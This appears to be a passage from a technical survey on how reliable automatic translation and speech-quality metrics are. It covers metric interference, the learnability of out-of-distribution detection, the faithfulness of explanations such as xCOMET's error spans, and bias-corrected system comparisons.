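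Unfamiliarity can't be the whole cause, because BLEU has no training data and fell much further, from 0.94 to 0.13 for English to German. A reference-free version of COMET improved in both of these language pairs. A good human translation may use different words from the reference, which would hurt any metric that compares the two.

### Outputs chosen by the metric

Choosing outputs by their scores creates errors even when every candidate is familiar. Suppose a system generates 20 equally good versions of a sentence, and the metric's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest score will be too high by 0.75 on average. A novelty detector would not flag this output, because all the versions came from the same system and look alike.

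Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference: the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system and evaluates it. In their main experiment, a language model produced 20 translations of each sentence and a metric chose one. They compared the result with the model's ordinary output on English to Chinese:

| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | chrF (matching characters) |
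|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Each trained metric gave higher scores to the translations selected using it, while the other metric scored them slightly below the ordinary output. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that when a new system gains 1.16 COMET points, people would normally prefer it more than 90 per cent of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that such estimates are probably too high when COMET was used to select the translations.

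In a comparison of individual sentences, COMET's score rose by almost 2 points on average for translations whose chrF score hadn't changed. About a third of the translations accounted for the disagreement between the metrics. Human ratings of another set of English-to-Chinese translations showed the same kind of distortion.

Switching to a second metric only partly solves the problem. Choosing translations by BLEURT also inflated COMET's scores for individual translations relative to chrF, though less strongly. The two metrics correlate at 0.75 on individual translations, which Pombal and colleagues attribute to their similar designs and training data.

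Interference can also be indirect. Pombal and colleagues used different metrics to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, then trained a translation model on each selection. Each metric again tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection. But most metrics scored all of these models above one trained on a random selection, so the improvement was probably real, though its size was uncertain.

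A correction called MintAdjust learns to predict the interfering metric's score from many other metrics' scores, using translations from systems that no metric has influenced. For an affected system, the predicted score replaces the original one. On WMT 2024 data, MintAdjust ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The other metrics may be distorted too, so the method depends on their distortions being smaller or partly cancelling out.

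### What a detector can learn from familiar data

A metric sometimes cannot detect an unfamiliar input because its features don't capture what makes the input unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance. The AUC was 0.537, close to chance, because the training task did not require features that distinguish a dog from a cat. A speech metric has a similar problem if fine-tuning keeps the features that predict ratings but discards those that would reveal an unfamiliar accent.

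They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of images. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information no real detector would have. The classifier still couldn't separate the harder cases. They treat its result as the best any detector could achieve with those features, although a more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better.

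Even when the features contain the necessary information, irrelevant ones can hide it. The version of wav2vec 2.0 that Wang and colleagues used gives each clip 768 features. If these were independent and normally distributed, the squared distance of familiar clips would have a standard deviation of about 39. A shift of three standard deviations in one feature, which would be obvious from that feature alone, adds only 9. Li and colleagues improved the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. They needed unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

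Learning theory leads to a similar conclusion that doesn't depend on a particular network. The learner gets samples of familiar inputs only, then must classify a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds overlap, no detector can be perfect. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems for this problem and gives conditions under which learning is possible.

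Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and infinitely many arrangements of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are consistent with what the learner has seen, so no amount of familiar data can show which gaps contain only familiar inputs.

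Detection becomes learnable with further assumptions. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one, anything within τ of a training sample must be familiar. A detector can accept those inputs and reject the rest, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the density of either kind changes smoothly.

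Nobody can guarantee such a distance for speech, and the amount of data needed could be enormous. If each of only 20 features is split into a high and a low half, there are more than a million combinations, and BVCC's 4,974 training clips could cover at most half a per cent of them. This is a worst case, because real speech occupies far fewer combinations. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data and standard tests have favourable properties.

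### Small checks, adaptation and error prediction

The most dependable response is to collect a few human ratings of the new material. Suppose a developer has listeners rate 50 clips from a new synthesiser, and the gap between the metric's score and the panel's mean has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.07, so the check would easily detect the metric overrating this synthesiser by 0.4. The check is less precise about how well the metric ranks the clips, since a correlation of 0.6 on 50 clips has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.39 to 0.75.

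Trokunov and colleagues point out that predictors were supposed to avoid the need for more human labels. With eight listeners per clip, though, this check needs 400 ratings, compared with almost 40,000 for BVCC's training set. The larger drawback is that somebody has to suspect a problem before ordering the check.

Zhan and colleagues adapt the metric to new material without ratings. Their method scores a batch of translations from one system 30 times with dropout and measures the spread of the scores. It then slightly adjusts only one scaling factor and the weights that combine the encoder's layers to reduce that spread. After up to five rounds, the adjusted metric scores the translations without dropout, and the method restores the original settings for the next system.

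Across three versions of COMET and three language pairs, the correlation with human ratings of systems rose by an average of 0.084 on TED talks and 0.017 on news. Much of the gain on the talks came from the reference-free version on Chinese to English, where the correlation rose from −0.21 to 0.26. The other eight correlations on the talks rose by an average of 0.036, though two of them fell. The method did not significantly improve results for individual sentences.

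Reducing disagreement between passes doesn't guarantee a better score, since they may agree on a wrong one. It also makes disagreement less useful as a warning, because once a method has adjusted the metric to make its passes agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the score is right. This is much the same problem as metric interference, but with the uncertainty estimate instead of the score.

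Direct error prediction estimates the size of the metric's error without first judging whether an input is novel. On the TED talks, the predicted error correlated with the actual error at 0.30 on average over the three language pairs, compared with 0.11 for dropout and 0.29 for the ensemble. The error predictor is also a trained model, so it can fail on inputs unlike its training data. A developer with several rated datasets could prepare it for unfamiliar material by training the metric repeatedly, leaving out a different dataset each time, and collecting the metric's errors on the one left out. The predictor would then learn from mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, though only of the kinds that those datasets contain.

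## What explanations reveal that uncertainty does not

An error predictor might estimate that a speech clip's score of 3.6 is off by half a point. A developer who sees this estimate knows to be careful with the clip, but not whether to look for a mispronounced word, a hiss or a fault in the metric. An explanation of a score describes how the metric arrived at it, or which properties of the sample would justify it. These can differ, because a metric can give a bad translation a low score for the wrong reason.

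### Four forms of explanation

Explanations of metric scores take four main forms:

- Error spans mark the stretches of the output that are wrong, often with a severity.
- Scores per quality dimension give separate numbers for aspects such as intelligibility and prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation).
- Written reasons describe the sample's faults and merits in sentences.
- Attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score.

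*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an Estonian sentence that a system translated as "Bronking tools were introduced during, but handholds were still made up of wood". The translation scored 0.3. One explanation highlights the words that are wrong, and another states that the translation has two lexical errors and an omission.

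The simplest kind of attribution removes one word at a time and scores the sentence again. Suppose "The train is late" scores 0.80, but 0.75 without "The" and 0.30 without "late". The attributions are 0.05 and 0.50, so the score depends much more on "late" than on "The". The attributions don't show whether "late" is a correct translation. A sentence with a missing word may also be unlike anything in the training data, which would make its score less reliable.

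For scores per dimension, Ulgen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis*, trained two models on recordings of natural speech. Each reads a text and predicts a sequence of codes for how it should sound. The intelligibility score is the average log-probability of the codes found in the synthetic clip:

(1/T) × Σ log p(code i | earlier codes, text)

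where T is the number of codes. The prosody score uses codes for pitch in the same way. A clip with clear words and odd intonation should do well on the first and badly on the second. But if the same clip also gets a low score from UTMOS, its prosody score doesn't show that UTMOS penalised the intonation, since a different model calculated it.

### Persuasive and faithful explanations

Leiter and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. Researchers can test plausibility by comparing the explanation with ones that people wrote, and faithfulness by removing the words with the highest attributions and checking whether the score changes sharply. People's opinions don't help test faithfulness, because an explanation can convince them without describing what the model did.

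A plausible explanation can even hide a failure. In the wrong-language test described earlier, COMETKiwi scored English text higher than partly Chinese text when the task was to translate into Chinese. A faithful explanation would show that the output language had little effect on the score. A merely plausible one might describe the English sentence as accurate and fluent, which is true, but omit that it is in the wrong language.

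Leiter and colleagues set out four goals for explainable translation metrics:

- diagnose and improve the metric
- make its scores more informative and accessible, especially to people who aren't experts
- speed up annotation, by letting people correct automatic labels instead of starting from nothing
- check for social biases, such as a metric that treats male names as more important than female ones

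Diagnosis and bias checks need faithful explanations. Annotators need only accurate error marks, however the metric arrived at its score.

### How xCOMET marks errors

*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) is a translation metric with two outputs, both fed by a large pretrained encoder. One predicts a score for the sentence, and the other labels each token in the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. The metric then joins neighbouring error tokens into a span and gives it the severity of its worst token.

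Training starts with about a million direct assessments, which have no error marks. It continues with MQM annotations, first with nearly all the weight on the labels and then with most of it on the score.

When a reference translation is available, xCOMET runs three times: with the source, with the reference and with both. It averages the label probabilities from the three runs to find the spans, then calculates a fourth score from them:

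e = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

score from spans = (25 − e) / 25, or 0 if e is 25 or more

The score from the spans has a weight of 2/9 in the final score, and the three directly predicted scores share the other 7/9. One major and two minor errors make e equal to 7, so the score from the spans is 0.72. If the other three scores are all 0.90, the final score is 0.86. It would have been 0.92 if xCOMET had marked no errors.

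The spans therefore faithfully explain part of the score. The other part doesn't have to agree with them, but across the test data the score from the spans correlated at 0.77 to 0.82 with the three direct predictions. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the shared encoder causes this agreement. A large gap between the span score and the direct predictions could serve as a failure monitor, though they don't test that use.

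The spans were less accurate than the scores based on them. The larger model's scores, when calculated from the spans alone, had an average correlation of 0.525 with human scores, slightly above the 0.507 of the 2022 version of COMET. But its spans had an F1 of only 0.280, and GPT-4's had 0.262. (F1 combines the share of marked text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that is marked, and 1 is perfect.) A metric can evidently get the number and severity of errors roughly right while marking the wrong words.

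In another test, Guerreiro and colleagues planted errors in English translations that xCOMET had rated faultless. xCOMET marked no errors in 0 to 17 per cent of the damaged translations, depending on the language pair, model size and type of error. It rarely missed a changed number. But its training data included artificially damaged translations, so these results may not apply to kinds of error absent from that data.

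### Whose errors should a metric find?

Annotators disagree about which words are errors. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which six professional translators corrected the same Italian and Dutch translations. It treated the words a translator changed as errors, although translators may also change words out of preference. The F1 between one translator's changes and the others' ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 and averaged 0.41. The larger xCOMET model reached 0.31.

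Which method seems best can also depend on the choice of annotator. When Sarti and colleagues used a single editor's changes as the standard, the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the leading methods largely overlapped. Counting how many of the six editors had changed each word gave higher correlations and a more reliable ranking. They therefore recommend using several sets of annotations.

On another set of Italian translations, the editor changed 51 to 60 per cent of the words that the two xCOMET models marked, but the models marked only 26 to 32 per cent of all the words the editor changed. A translator who checked only the marked words would miss most of these. Sarti and colleagues improved the results by adding up xCOMET's probabilities of a minor, major and critical error for each word, which gives the explanation its own uncertainty estimate. On the six-editor data, this raised the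 larger model's F1 to 0.37 at the best cut-off, which a user would have to choose with annotated examples.

### High scores for bad social media translations

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, tested xCOMET on English translations of 1,444 Chinese social media comments, a kind of text mostly missing from its training data. People rated each translation from 0 to 3. In 29.36 per cent of the validation samples, people rated the translation 0 or 1 but xCOMET scored it above 0.7. The dataset has equal numbers of translations at each rating, so this is about 59 per cent of those rated 0 or 1.

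In one example, a comment asked what something had cost, using the Chinese word for "meter", which is also internet slang for money. The system translated the comment as a question about how many "meters" the person had bought, and the translation scored 0.880.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that metrics give higher scores to translations with more severe errors. xCOMET's average score was 0.568 for translations without errors, 0.765 for those with minor errors, 0.764 for moderate errors and 0.743 for severe ones. The only rise is between the first two groups, so it is more precise to say that xCOMET scored correct translations too low and hardly distinguished between degrees of error. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its bias toward literal translations.

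Their results for xCOMET use only its scores, not the error spans it predicts, and the error spans in their data come from human annotators. If xCOMET marked "meters" as an error, the explanation would have given users a reason to doubt the high score, but if it marked nothing, the explanation would have made the score more convincing. The second outcome is more likely because xCOMET's spans and scores are correlated on ordinary test data, but confirming it would require the predicted spans.

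### Metrics that write an analysis first

Omissions are hard to show with spans because the translation contains no word to mark. A written analysis can mention what is missing. In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of three sizes to discuss a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, then give a score from 0 to 100. In one example, the English source mentions waiting a few days for a purchase so that a gig worker isn't "worked to the bone". The German translation refers to wages expiring. Remedy-R identifies that phrase as wrong in its analysis and gives the translation a score of 65.

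Training uses about 60,000 pairs of translations with human scores. The model analyses and scores both translations in a pair. It earns no reward if it puts them in the wrong order, and otherwise earns

1 − β × (penalty for distance from the human scores)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward depends only on the scores, so a true analysis and an invented one earn the same if they lead to the same numbers. Tan and colleagues tried adding a penalty for poor explanations, but it had little effect and they left it out. The largest model ordered 91.6 per cent of system pairs correctly on WMT's 2022 data, against 89.8 per cent for a prompted GPT-4.

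To test whether the analyses were faithful, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 900 of them with the source sentences and translations, and had it rate how well those texts supported each analysis. The average ratings for the three model sizes were between 77 and 80. These ratings measure whether the analyses are true, according to another language model. They don't measure faithfulness as Leiter and colleagues use the term, because GPT-4o mini didn't examine how Remedy-R arrived at its scores.

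They also tested whether a translation model revised its own work better with Remedy-R's analysis than without it. For the middle-sized models, the average xCOMET score rose from 68.2 to 70.4 without the analysis and to 71.6 with it. For the smallest and largest models, the analysis added 0.7 and 1.2 points to the unaided revision. Some of the comments must therefore have identified faults that the translator could fix, at least as xCOMET measures them, but comments can be useful for revision without explaining the score.

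### Descriptions of defects in speech and audio

Audio language models, which take sound as well as text, can describe a clip's defects in words. *Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment* (2026) tests these descriptions by using GPT-4o to extract the scores, defects and time intervals, then comparing the defects and intervals with reference annotations. It scores each interval by dividing its overlap with the reference interval by the total time the two cover. If a model places a click between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds and the reference places it between 1.5 and 2.5, the result is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33.

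In *CoTTAGE*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name to judge sound effects and other audio generated from a written prompt. To create its training data, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each clip with its average human rating and asked for reasoning that led to that rating. The resulting text gives possible reasons for the score rather than the raters' own. After the researchers trained the model further on preferences derived from the ratings, three people compared its reasons with those of other models on 50 clips. Excluding ties, the annotators preferred CoTTAGE's reasons to those of Qwen2.5-Omni, the model it was built from, in 75.7 per cent of comparisons about relevance to the prompt and 63.4 per cent of those about audio quality. These comparisons measure how plausible the reasons are and, because the annotators heard the clips, to some degree how accurate they are.

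A model's explanation can also match its overall verdict but not its more detailed judgments. *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) evaluates a model that assesses second-language speech. The model's explanations agreed well with its own labels for sentences, but much less well with its labels for individual words. The explanations were also often neutral in tone where human raters had been negative.

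Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, came closer to testing faithfulness. They changed one property of a speech clip, then checked whether the model's judgement changed and whether its reason mentioned the property. The table gives results for UniSRM, one of the six models they tested. Preferences count a tie as half, so 50 per cent means no preference:

| Change to the clip | Preference for the changed clip | Reasons that mention the change |
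|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.5% | under 1% |
| One second of silence added at each end | 6.9% | about 1% |
| Same speech repeated | 44.7% | 10.5% |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 84.6% | at most 3% |

The loudness result is weak evidence against the reasons, because loudness affected few of the choices. The silence result is much stronger evidence, because UniSRM almost always rejected the clip padded with silence, yet its reasons were about naturalness and prosody. Huo and colleagues searched for specific words, so they may have missed vaguer references, but a developer who read those reasons would not have learned to trim the silence.

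### Three kinds of failure

An explanation is most useful when a score is badly wrong and the stated reason is obviously false. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the prompt asked for a motor that picks up speed, cuts out and slowly stops, but the generated clip was a steady drone. Qwen2.5-Omni described a motor that slowed down and stopped, and gave the clip 4.50, while the average human rating was 2.10. If the model gave about 4.5 every time it scored the clip, a monitor based on the spread of its scores would not flag the error. Anyone who read the explanation and listened to the clip would notice that the motor never stops.

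However, a model can give a false reason for a judgement that listeners share. Another model that Huo and colleagues tested compared two recordings of a person saying the same sentence, one in a neutral voice and one in a sad voice. It gave the neutral recording a 9 and the sad one a 2, calling the sad one "highly artificial and robotic". That reason was false, since both recordings were of a human, but the model's preference matched that of listeners in the study, who strongly preferred neutral speech to sad speech. Lin and colleagues observe that Qwen2.5-Omni's scores were often inaccurate when its reasons were unsupported, but they don't report how often.

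The opposite failure is a correct reason with a badly scaled score. *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* describes a case study of Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter audio language model, on the synthetic speech in SOMOS. When asked directly for a score, the model nearly always gave more than 4.5. When it had to discuss qualities such as prosody and naturalness first, it sometimes identified a robotic voice or digital artefacts but still gave a high score.

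The researchers next had Qwen2-Audio write only descriptions, and had a text model, Llama 3, turn them into scores. Across four settings, the scores' correlation with listeners' ratings ranged from 0.04 to 0.25. They conclude that Qwen2-Audio recognises quality to some extent but struggles to express it as a number. The evidence for this is thin, since even the highest correlation accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. When asked whether the speech in 600 clips was slow, normal or fast, the model had an average F1 of 0.22, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing, so many of its descriptions were probably wrong too.

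Fine-tuning the model to return only a number raised the correlation to 0.65, higher than UTMOSv2's 0.43. When the training target put the number inside a stock sentence, the correlation was 0.04, compared with 0.63 for the bare number under the same settings. The researchers attribute this to the many ordinary words in the target, which let the model reduce its training loss without learning the score. Training a model to produce text can therefore make its scores worse, though this test used a stock sentence rather than an explanation.

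Numerical methods handle badly scaled scores better than explanations do. A developer with some rated clips can measure how much too high the scores are and correct them, or widen the prediction intervals to allow for the error. An explanation such as "robotic voice" doesn't show whether listeners would give the clip a 2 or a 3.5.

Numerical estimates are also better for clips on which listeners split. For the clip that four people rated 1 and four rated 5, a network trained on the spread of ratings could predict a variance near 4. A written reason might call the voice clear but robotic, which suggests a cause for the disagreement but doesn't show that people disagreed. In Huo and colleagues' study, listeners were divided over happy and neutral versions of the same sentence, choosing the happy one 41 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Three of the five models that compared clips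 significantly preferred the happy version. Their reasons rarely mentioned the emotion, let alone that listeners might disagree about it.

### Can people check the explanations?

The main objection to explanations is that most of them are predictions too. xCOMET's spans and scores come from the same encoder, so an unfamiliar idiom can make both wrong. A fluent explanation may also make people trust a bad score more than they would without it.

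The usual argument for explanations is that people can check them one item at a time. Testing a stated standard deviation of 0.3 takes many rated clips, because a large error on one clip can happen even when the estimate is right. But a listener can check the claim that a motor stops by playing the clip once, and people who would rate the clip differently should still agree on whether it stops.

But the person checking an explanation needs the right knowledge. Someone who doesn't know the Chinese slang for money has no reason to question "meters", and many people use machine translation because they can't read the source. Checking the marked errors also doesn't reveal the ones the metric missed. Even a true reason doesn't guarantee a reasonable score, as Qwen2-Audio's comments on robotic voices show.

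Checking explanations also takes time, because a person who listens to a clip to verify its explanation has done much of the work of rating it. A developer can reduce that work by checking the clips with the most uncertain scores first, but this would miss a case like the motor if the model gave the same wrong score every time. Checking a few other explanations at random gives the developer some chance of finding such errors.

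## Uncertainty when comparing systems

Researchers often want to know only which of two systems is better, so they average the scores of individual clips. Averaging cancels some of the errors in those scores, but others stay the same however many clips are included, so researchers may still need an error bar or an explanation for each clip.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the metric's score for clip i from system A is the human rating plus b_A + e_i. The bias b_A is the same for all of the system's clips. The errors e_i are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The metric's average over n clips is then off by

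b_A + (e_1 + … + e_n) / n

The second part has a standard deviation of s/√n. If s is 0.5, that is 0.05 for 100 clips and 0.005 for 10,000. The bias b_A doesn't depend on n. The difference between the scores of systems A and B includes b_A − b_B, so a bias that all systems share cancels out.

The results for UTMOS on BVCC, given earlier, suggest that the bias can be large. The single network's typical error was 0.50 for a clip and 0.34 for a system. BVCC's test set has about six clips per system, so if the errors were independent, averaging would have reduced the system error to about 0.20. Together, the two measured errors imply a typical bias of about 0.3 points, though some of that could be a shift common to all systems.

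A developer therefore can't get a system's error bar by dividing the error bar for one clip by √n, where n is the number of clips. For 1,000 clips, this would give 0.016, about a twentieth of the likely bias.

### What a bootstrap interval misses

Researchers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around a system's average score. They draw as many clips as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some clips appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the average. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the averages. The interval shows how much the average would vary with a different choice of clips. It doesn't show the metric's bias, which affects every resample equally.

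Suppose listeners would rate two systems equally, but the metric scores system A 0.2 higher on average. The score difference has a standard deviation of 0.6 across sentences. With 20 sentences, the 95 per cent interval for the average difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.46 and includes zero. With 500 sentences, it runs from about 0.15 to 0.25, so the developer would confidently report an improvement that doesn't exist.

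Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested such intervals on pairs of translation systems using GEMBA, a prompted language model that scores on the same scale as the human raters. The 95 per cent intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference in human scores only about 30 per cent of the time.

Speech competitions provide examples of large biases. *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Zhang, Saijo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one entry came first of 23 systems on DNSMOS but 18th with listeners. DNSMOS scored it 0.20 above the competition's overall winner, while listeners rated it 0.47 below. The bias can be extreme when a system is trained to raise a metric's score. *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues, 2024)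 describes a system whose developers trained it against DNSMOS. It scored 3.56, against 2.84 for the unprocessed noisy recordings, but listeners rated its overall quality below that of those recordings. *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026) reports a smaller test in which 11 listeners rated none of three versions optimised for predicted MOS above the original.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) estimates how much of a metric's error comes from bias. BLEURT picked the wrong system in 12.8 per cent of pairs of translation systems. It would still have been wrong in 10.8 per cent with an unlimited test set and error-free human judgments, so more test sentences would hardly have helped.

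A biased metric can still be better than a small human evaluation, which has more sampling error. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore was about as accurate at comparing systems as 600 human ratings per system. They assumed that the ratings themselves were unbiased.

### Metrics that treat systems unequally

von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, propose a measure of how unequally a metric treats systems. They use the translations of all systems together to fit a rising curve that converts metric scores to human ratings. They then calculate, for each system,

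expected deviation = average converted score − average human rating

A positive value means that the metric overrates the system. The metric's system dependence is the largest expected deviation minus the smallest.

One study tested xCOMET on 15 Chinese-to-English systems, using MQM ratings, where 0 is perfect and errors give negative scores. The expected deviation was −0.82 for the system that people rated best and 2.00 for the one they rated worst. The difference between these, 2.82 points, is the system dependence. The systems' average human ratings spanned 4.47 points.

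To check for sampling noise, von Däniken and colleagues repeatedly split one system's ratings into random halves and treated the halves as separate systems. The largest system dependence from these splits was 0.68, far below the observed 2.82. For English to German, which had fewer rated segments, the largest value from the splits was 2.44, compared with an observed 2.83, so noise could explain much of that result.

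However, a metric can have a high system dependence even if it treats every system alike. If its scores are noisy, a very high score is partly luck, so the fitted curve pulls the converted scores toward the overall average. This makes good systems look underrated and bad ones overrated, which is roughly the pattern for xCOMET. In a simple linear model, this effect alone gives a system dependence of (1 − r²) times the range of the human averages, where r is the item-level correlation. For xCOMET, with a reported correlation of 0.65 and a range of 4.47, that is about 2.6 points. The split-half check can't detect this effect because both halves come from the same system.

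Changes in rank are better evidence of unequal treatment, because this effect doesn't change the order of systems. People rated ONLINE-M more than a point above NLLB-Greedy, but xCOMET gave NLLB-Greedy the higher average.

### Do predictors and listeners prefer the same system?

Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, tested six MOS predictors on speech enhancement systems. They measured how often each predictor reached the same verdict on a pair of systems as listeners did:

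1. Draw test clips with replacement, using the same selection for every system.
2. For each pair of systems, calculate the difference in average human MOS and the difference in average predicted MOS.
3. Convert each difference to a win, a loss or a tie, counting differences of up to 0.125 as ties.
4. Record the share of pairs on which the two verdicts match.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results.

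One dataset was the CHiME-7 listening test that Leglaive and colleagues describe, with four systems and the unprocessed recordings. The other was URGENT 2024, with 23 systems, again counting the unprocessed recordings. The table gives the agreement on verdicts and, in brackets, the rank correlation between predicted and human system averages:

| Predictor | CHiME-7 | URGENT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UniVERSA-Ext | 62.0% (0.900) | 76.8% (0.938) |
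| SCOREQ | 65.7% (0.900) | 73.6% (0.926) |
| Distill-MOS | 49.4% (0.700) | 73.1% (0.755) |
| UTMOS | 9.4% (0.200) | 72.8% (0.902) |
| NISQA | 40.9% (0.200) | 67.1% (0.702) |
| DNSMOS | 30.8% (−0.100) | 52.9% (0.556) |
| Average of all six scores | 40.8% (0.300) | 79.8% (0.958) |
| Majority vote of all six | 42.5% | 70.4% |

Random guessing among the three verdicts would be right a third of the time. The best result for a single predictor was 76.8 per cent, which still means a wrong verdict on almost one pair in four. Rank correlation did not reliably predict agreement with listeners. UTMOS and NISQA had the same correlation on CHiME-7, but NISQA agreed with listeners four times as often.

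Averaging the six predictors gave better agreement than any one of them on URGENT, but worse agreement than four of them on CHiME-7. Like the ensembles used to estimate uncertainty for single items, an average of predictors can't remove a bias its members share. The best combinations reached 80.6 per cent on CHiME-7 and 83.1 per cent on URGENT, but Kusunoki and colleagues identified them using the human ratings of the same systems.

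The CHiME-7 results are less certain because five systems make only ten pairs, so each pair changes the agreement by 10 percentage points. UTMOS usually got exactly one pair right. The organisers had also chosen some of the systems for their high DNSMOS scores, including the one trained against DNSMOS, which made the test unusually hard for DNSMOS. Kusunoki and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of 50 to 70 per cent for SCOREQ, but they resampled clips rather than systems, so the interval doesn't show how much the agreement would change with five other systems. *Verify with Caution* (2025) raises a similar concern about metrics that check whether generated text is factually supported, because the datasets used to test them contain at most six systems.

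### Close calls and the tie threshold

Kusunoki and colleagues give two reasons for the threshold of 0.125. First, the smallest difference that a standard significance test could detect was 0.122 on CHiME-7 and 0.131 on URGENT. Second, each clip had eight ratings, so its MOS could change only in steps of 0.125. The second reason is weak because an average over hundreds of clips can change in much smaller steps.

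A larger problem is that the same threshold applies to human and predicted differences, although the two may have different scales. In Zhang and colleagues' results, average MOS ranges from 2.82 to 3.52 across the processed systems, while NISQA ranges from 2.39 to 3.94. With this wider range, NISQA would turn many human ties into wins even if it ranked the systems perfectly. It predicted a win where listeners had no preference for 20.6 per cent of the URGENT pairs, and a tie where they had one for only 4.0 per cent.

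Most of the errors on URGENT involved ties. Depending on the predictor, 20.8 to 40.4 per cent of pairs were ties for either the listeners or the predictor but not both. Predictors reversed the listeners' ranking in at most 7.6 per cent of pairs. They are therefore much more reliable for large differences than for the small improvements that many papers report.

### Adapting a predictor to the systems

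Kusunoki and colleagues also fine-tuned five of the predictors on rated clips, using 300 from CHiME-7 or 1,000 from URGENT. They left out DNSMOS because its published format made fine-tuning difficult. In the "known" condition, the training clips could come from the systems and speakers under test. In the "unknown" condition, they came from other systems and speakers:

| Predictor | CHiME-7, original | Known | Unknown | URGENT, original | Known | Unknown |
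|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVERSA-Ext | 62.0% | 96.7% | 81.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| SCOREQ | 65.7% | 98.2% | 85.9% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| UTMOS | 9.4% | 87.7% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| Distill-MOS | 49.4% | 98.8% | 44.2% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 69.6% |
| NISQA | 40.9% | 85.7% | 40.3% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 64.8% |

On CHiME-7, adaptation helped far more when the systems were known. This difference may be exaggerated, because each test set consisted of one speaker's clips from two systems, and the same clips also appeared in sets that paired either system with a third. Unless the researchers removed these duplicates, some predictors learned from the ratings they were tested on. The "unknown" condition was also slightly easy, since the training data could still include unprocessed recordings, which appear in four of the ten CHiME-7 pairs. On URGENT, which has many more systems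 and types of distortion, the gains were small and some predictors got worse.

### Correcting the average with a few ratings

A developer who has ratings of the system under test can correct the metric's average without retraining the metric. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a large number N of unrated clips and a small number n of rated ones:

corrected average = average metric score on the unrated clips + average of (human − metric) on the rated clips

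The second term estimates the bias and removes it. The 95 per cent interval is

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(σ_d² / n + σ_f² / N)

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the human-minus-metric differences and σ_f is that of the metric's scores.

Suppose the metric's average is 3.9, and on 200 rated clips the human scores average 0.3 below the metric's, with the differences having a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected average is 3.6. If the unrated set is very large, the second term under the root is close to zero and the margin is 1.96 × 0.5/√200, or about 0.07. If human scores vary between clips with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 200 ratings alone would give a margin of 0.11. The developer would need about 512 rated clips to reduce that to 0.07.

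The interval is valid however biased the metric is, but only if the rated clips are a random sample of the same material as the unrated ones and there are enough of them for their average to be roughly normally distributed. The metric also must not have been trained on their ratings, which would make its errors look too small. If the same few listeners rate every clip and are unusually strict, the interval won't reflect that. A correction for one system can't be reused for another, because the bias may be different.

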